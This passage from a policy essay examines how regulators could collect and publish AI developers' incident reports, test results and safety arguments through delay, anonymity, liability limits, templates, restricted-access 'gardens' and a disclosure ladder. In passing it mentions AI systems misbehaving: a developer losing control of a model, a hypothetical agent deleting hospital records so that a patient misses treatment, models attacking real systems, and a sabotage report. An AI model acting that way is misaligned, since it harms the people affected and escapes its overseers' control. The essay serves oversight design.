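Under this design, companies would still fear a bad verdict even though they no longer feared being quoted. Depositors withdrew money from banks named in public enforcement orders, although the orders contained none of the banks' own writing. Regulators may also protect themselves by being cautious about what they publish. At the time of GAO's report, the two agencies that reviewed the living wills had not disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible. A company could exploit this caution by supplying too little for officials to reach a firm conclusion, or by claiming that the most embarrassing passages of a draft were trade secrets, as Theranos did.

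### Delay and anonymity

Delaying publication helps when the harm from disclosure fades with time. Depositors who learn in 2031 about a problem their bank fixed in 2026 have little reason to run, and a software company can repair a weakness before attackers read about it. Delay protects a company from lawsuits only if it lasts past the deadline for suing, in which case injured people lose their chance to sue.

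The best evidence on delay comes from the Federal Reserve committee whose newer members spoke differently once they knew that transcripts would be published after five years. Even when publication is long delayed, expecting an audience apparently still has some of its good and bad effects on what people say.

Companies can exploit a delay that ends with an event they control. If a regulator will publish only after a developer has fixed a fault, the developer can postpone publication indefinitely by leaving the last repair unfinished. Setting a latest release date when the company files would prevent that.

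Anonymous publication does little to protect a company's reputation in a small industry. Suppose a regulator announces that one of five developers lost control of a model. The other four have good reason to say that it wasn't them, and once they do, everyone knows who it was. US law prevents this kind of inference in banking by forbidding banks to reveal their ratings. A legislature might have trouble justifying a similar ban on truthful denials of an AI accident.

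Combining several years of incidents would make it harder to guess which developer was involved in each. But if developers did stay anonymous, customers would see only the industry average and couldn't avoid a developer with a terrible record.

### Limits on how others may use a report

A legislature can also let everyone read a report but restrict what they do with it. It could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, or bar the regulator from basing a fine on it. These limits address the fear of lawsuits and punishment, which exists even without publication, though publication can make it worse.

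The usual objection to such limits is that they shelter wrongdoing, but how much they do so depends on what they cover. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, a patient misses urgent treatment, and the developer files a public report. If the law keeps only the report out of court, the patient loses a convenient document but can still sue and establish the facts by demanding the agent's logs and questioning the engineers.

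For the same reason, the limit may not reassure the company much. A lawyer who reads the public report will know which logs to ask for. DuPont might have feared a public notice about its workers' blood even if the notice had been inadmissible in court, because the families could have used it to find the test results.

Immunity for the underlying conduct would reassure companies more, but it would also shelter more wrongdoing. The Danish aviation law combined immunity with confidentiality, so its results don't show what either would do alone. The evidence about companies is mixed. Companies sent EPA thousands of studies after it capped penalties in 1991 and threatened those that didn't take part. But state laws that protected companies' environmental audits seem to have changed little.

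The earlier worked example suggests why protection should depend on prompt reporting. Publication raised the cost of reporting a hazard to 50 in that example, and with a one-in-four chance of discovery, the fine had to be 150. Suppose a limit on lawsuits lowers the cost to 35. If the limit also protects companies caught hiding a hazard, the necessary fine falls to 105. If it protects only companies that report on time, the fine falls to 90, because a company that hides the hazard still risks the full cost of 50.

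A company could abuse a carelessly written limit by copying its most damaging records into a report and then claiming protection for the originals. The law should therefore protect only the report itself, and it can deny protection in cases of deliberate harm or gross negligence, as Denmark's law does.

### Leaving less room for vagueness

Fixed templates and required tests make it harder for companies to protect themselves by writing vaguely, though publication remains just as painful. The pesticide rules limit vagueness by listing the effects that companies must report, including minor ones. Without a common format for their failure plans, banks each defined "core business lines" in their own way, so Bright and colleagues couldn't use those lines to compare the banks' complexity.

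A bad template can also do harm. The spreadsheets that device makers sent to the FDA had no space for the details a surgeon would want. The Anthropic staff survey had a single answer option for all probabilities below 50 percent. If a regulator had required that survey, every developer would have had to repeat the mistake. A form therefore also needs an open question, such as which results point against the company's conclusion.

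Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If regulators require a particular test, a developer that would rather not know the result can't skip it. But the developer can still train its model to do well on that test and run no others, so regulators would have to change the tests often or let outsiders run them.

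Penalties for omission target companies that leave facts out, but someone first has to notice the omission. Employees are often the only people who can. Two Theranos employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, warned the laboratory regulator and then faced legal threats and large financial losses. Morten concludes that whistleblowers are valuable but that regulators shouldn't depend on them.

Unlike employees, auditors don't have to risk their careers to report a gap, and Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A company that expects audits or employee reports might keep its doubts out of writing and tell fewer employees about them. It could also try to narrow an audit's scope. Penalties for failing to keep records would address the first tactic, but they wouldn't cover unrecorded conversations.

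### Secrets for selected readers

A regulator that releases a document under the Freedom of Information Act must give it to anyone who asks, whether a cancer researcher or a rival drug company, and can't attach conditions. Morten argues that this choice between total secrecy and total disclosure pushes agencies toward secrecy.

The act doesn't stop an agency from releasing information on its own initiative, and an agency that does so can choose who sees the information and on what terms. Morten proposes that agencies set up "bounded gardens" of company secrets. For example, the federal road-safety agency could collect data on the everyday driving of self-driving cars and let established safety researchers study it. The agency would exclude rival carmakers and forbid researchers to sell the data or pass it on. The data would probably still be a trade secret in law, because sharing a secret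 under reasonable restrictions doesn't end its legal protection. Some agencies would need new legislation to do this, because Congress has forbidden them to disclose trade secrets.

Morten gives two replies to the worry that companies would become less forthcoming. First, agencies don't need companies' goodwill because they can withhold approval of a product or open an investigation. Second, the restrictions would limit the harm to companies. The first reply is strong when a company refuses to hand over a study but weaker when it hands over a vague one.

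The second reply depends on what the company fears. A garden keeps secrets from competitors, but it is partly meant to let researchers expose dangerous products. Morten doesn't count the resulting loss of sales as a harm the law should prevent, and the Supreme Court took a similar view in a case about pesticide data. That position is reasonable, but it gives a company afraid of bad publicity nearly as much reason to write guardedly for a garden as for the general public. Such a company could also lobby to have its sharpest critics excluded as irresponsible users.

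### Proposals for AI

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a system for AI reporting in 2024, before any of the state laws existed. Developers would tell governments how they train their models. Information about dangers, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, if those developers shared their own. Governments would see who had filed each report, while other readers might get an anonymous version. Kolt and colleagues concede that those readers might still recognize a developer from the tests it ran.

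They would also protect companies from liability arising from taking part, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. They acknowledge that a training method that makes a model safer poses a problem, because it is both a safeguard and a commercial secret. A company that wanted to avoid expert criticism would have a reason to call the method a secret.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out a ladder with four levels of disclosure. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

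| Level | What readers get | Example: a test of a model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, methods and overall results | Anyone can rerun the test |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details | The score, but not the prompts that produced the attack |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | Full transcripts, for approved testers |
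| Delayed release | A notice now and the material later | The attack code, once the flaw has a fix |

The more original part of the proposal is its rules on who may withhold material. A committee with at least one outside member would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the misuse would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. A public log would list the type of material withheld, who approved the decision and the review date. Outsiders could appeal the decision to a committee with some new members.

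Such a log would have helped readers of Anthropic's sabotage report, who couldn't tell that the company had described an experiment's flaws to METR but left them out of the published version. It wouldn't reveal an experiment that the company never mentioned to the committee. Navaie designed the ladder for research papers rather than legal filings, and has tested whether reviewers can score papers consistently against the wider code. That test doesn't show whether the ladder makes anyone franker.

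*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Participants favored sharing general findings widely, but detailed attack scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies. They thought outsiders might often learn more from the structure of a risk estimate than from its exact numbers, which are also more sensitive. They worried about a developer that discloses a danger before anyone has a fix, and suggested legal protection so that it would have no reason to stay silent.

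Participants also wanted an independent body to collect reports, modeled on the aviation reporting system run by NASA, the US space agency. That precedent has the same weakness as Denmark's, since people who report their own aviation mistakes have no product to sell. The workshop is evidence of what informed people think would work, but neither Jackson and colleagues nor Kolt and colleagues tested whether their proposals changed what companies disclosed.

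### Incident reports, test results and safety arguments

The case for confidentiality is strongest for incident reports, at least at first. The company must write one within days, often before it knows the cause, and may expect lawsuits. It could file in confidence, attach the logs, and receive limited protection from penalties only if it met the deadline. The regulator would then publish its own account, naming the company, by a fixed date, or immediately if people needed the information to protect themselves. The delay would give the company time to correct early mistakes, such as Anthropic's first explanation of why its models attacked real systems.

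Test results need much less secrecy. A company has little room to be vague about a score on a required test, and once it releases a model, outsiders can run the test themselves. The regulator could therefore publish results promptly in a fixed format, including failures, and show dangerous details only to vetted researchers. If the company uses a model only internally, an outside tester with access would have to check the results.

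The document arguing that a model is safe is the hardest to protect, because it consists largely of judgments. The best approach is to split it. The company would give the regulator its full reasoning, including its doubts, and publish a summary with the conclusion, the main reasons and the most serious objections it knows of. An independent reviewer would read both and report publicly on whether the summary was fair. Outside evaluators already do something like this at Anthropic and OpenAI, but independent checks are rare in the research that safety arguments draw on. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

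A company might still write its confidential argument cautiously because it knows the evaluator's opinion will become public. But if the company calls a risk "low", the evaluator can ask for a numerical estimate and the names of the employees who disagreed.
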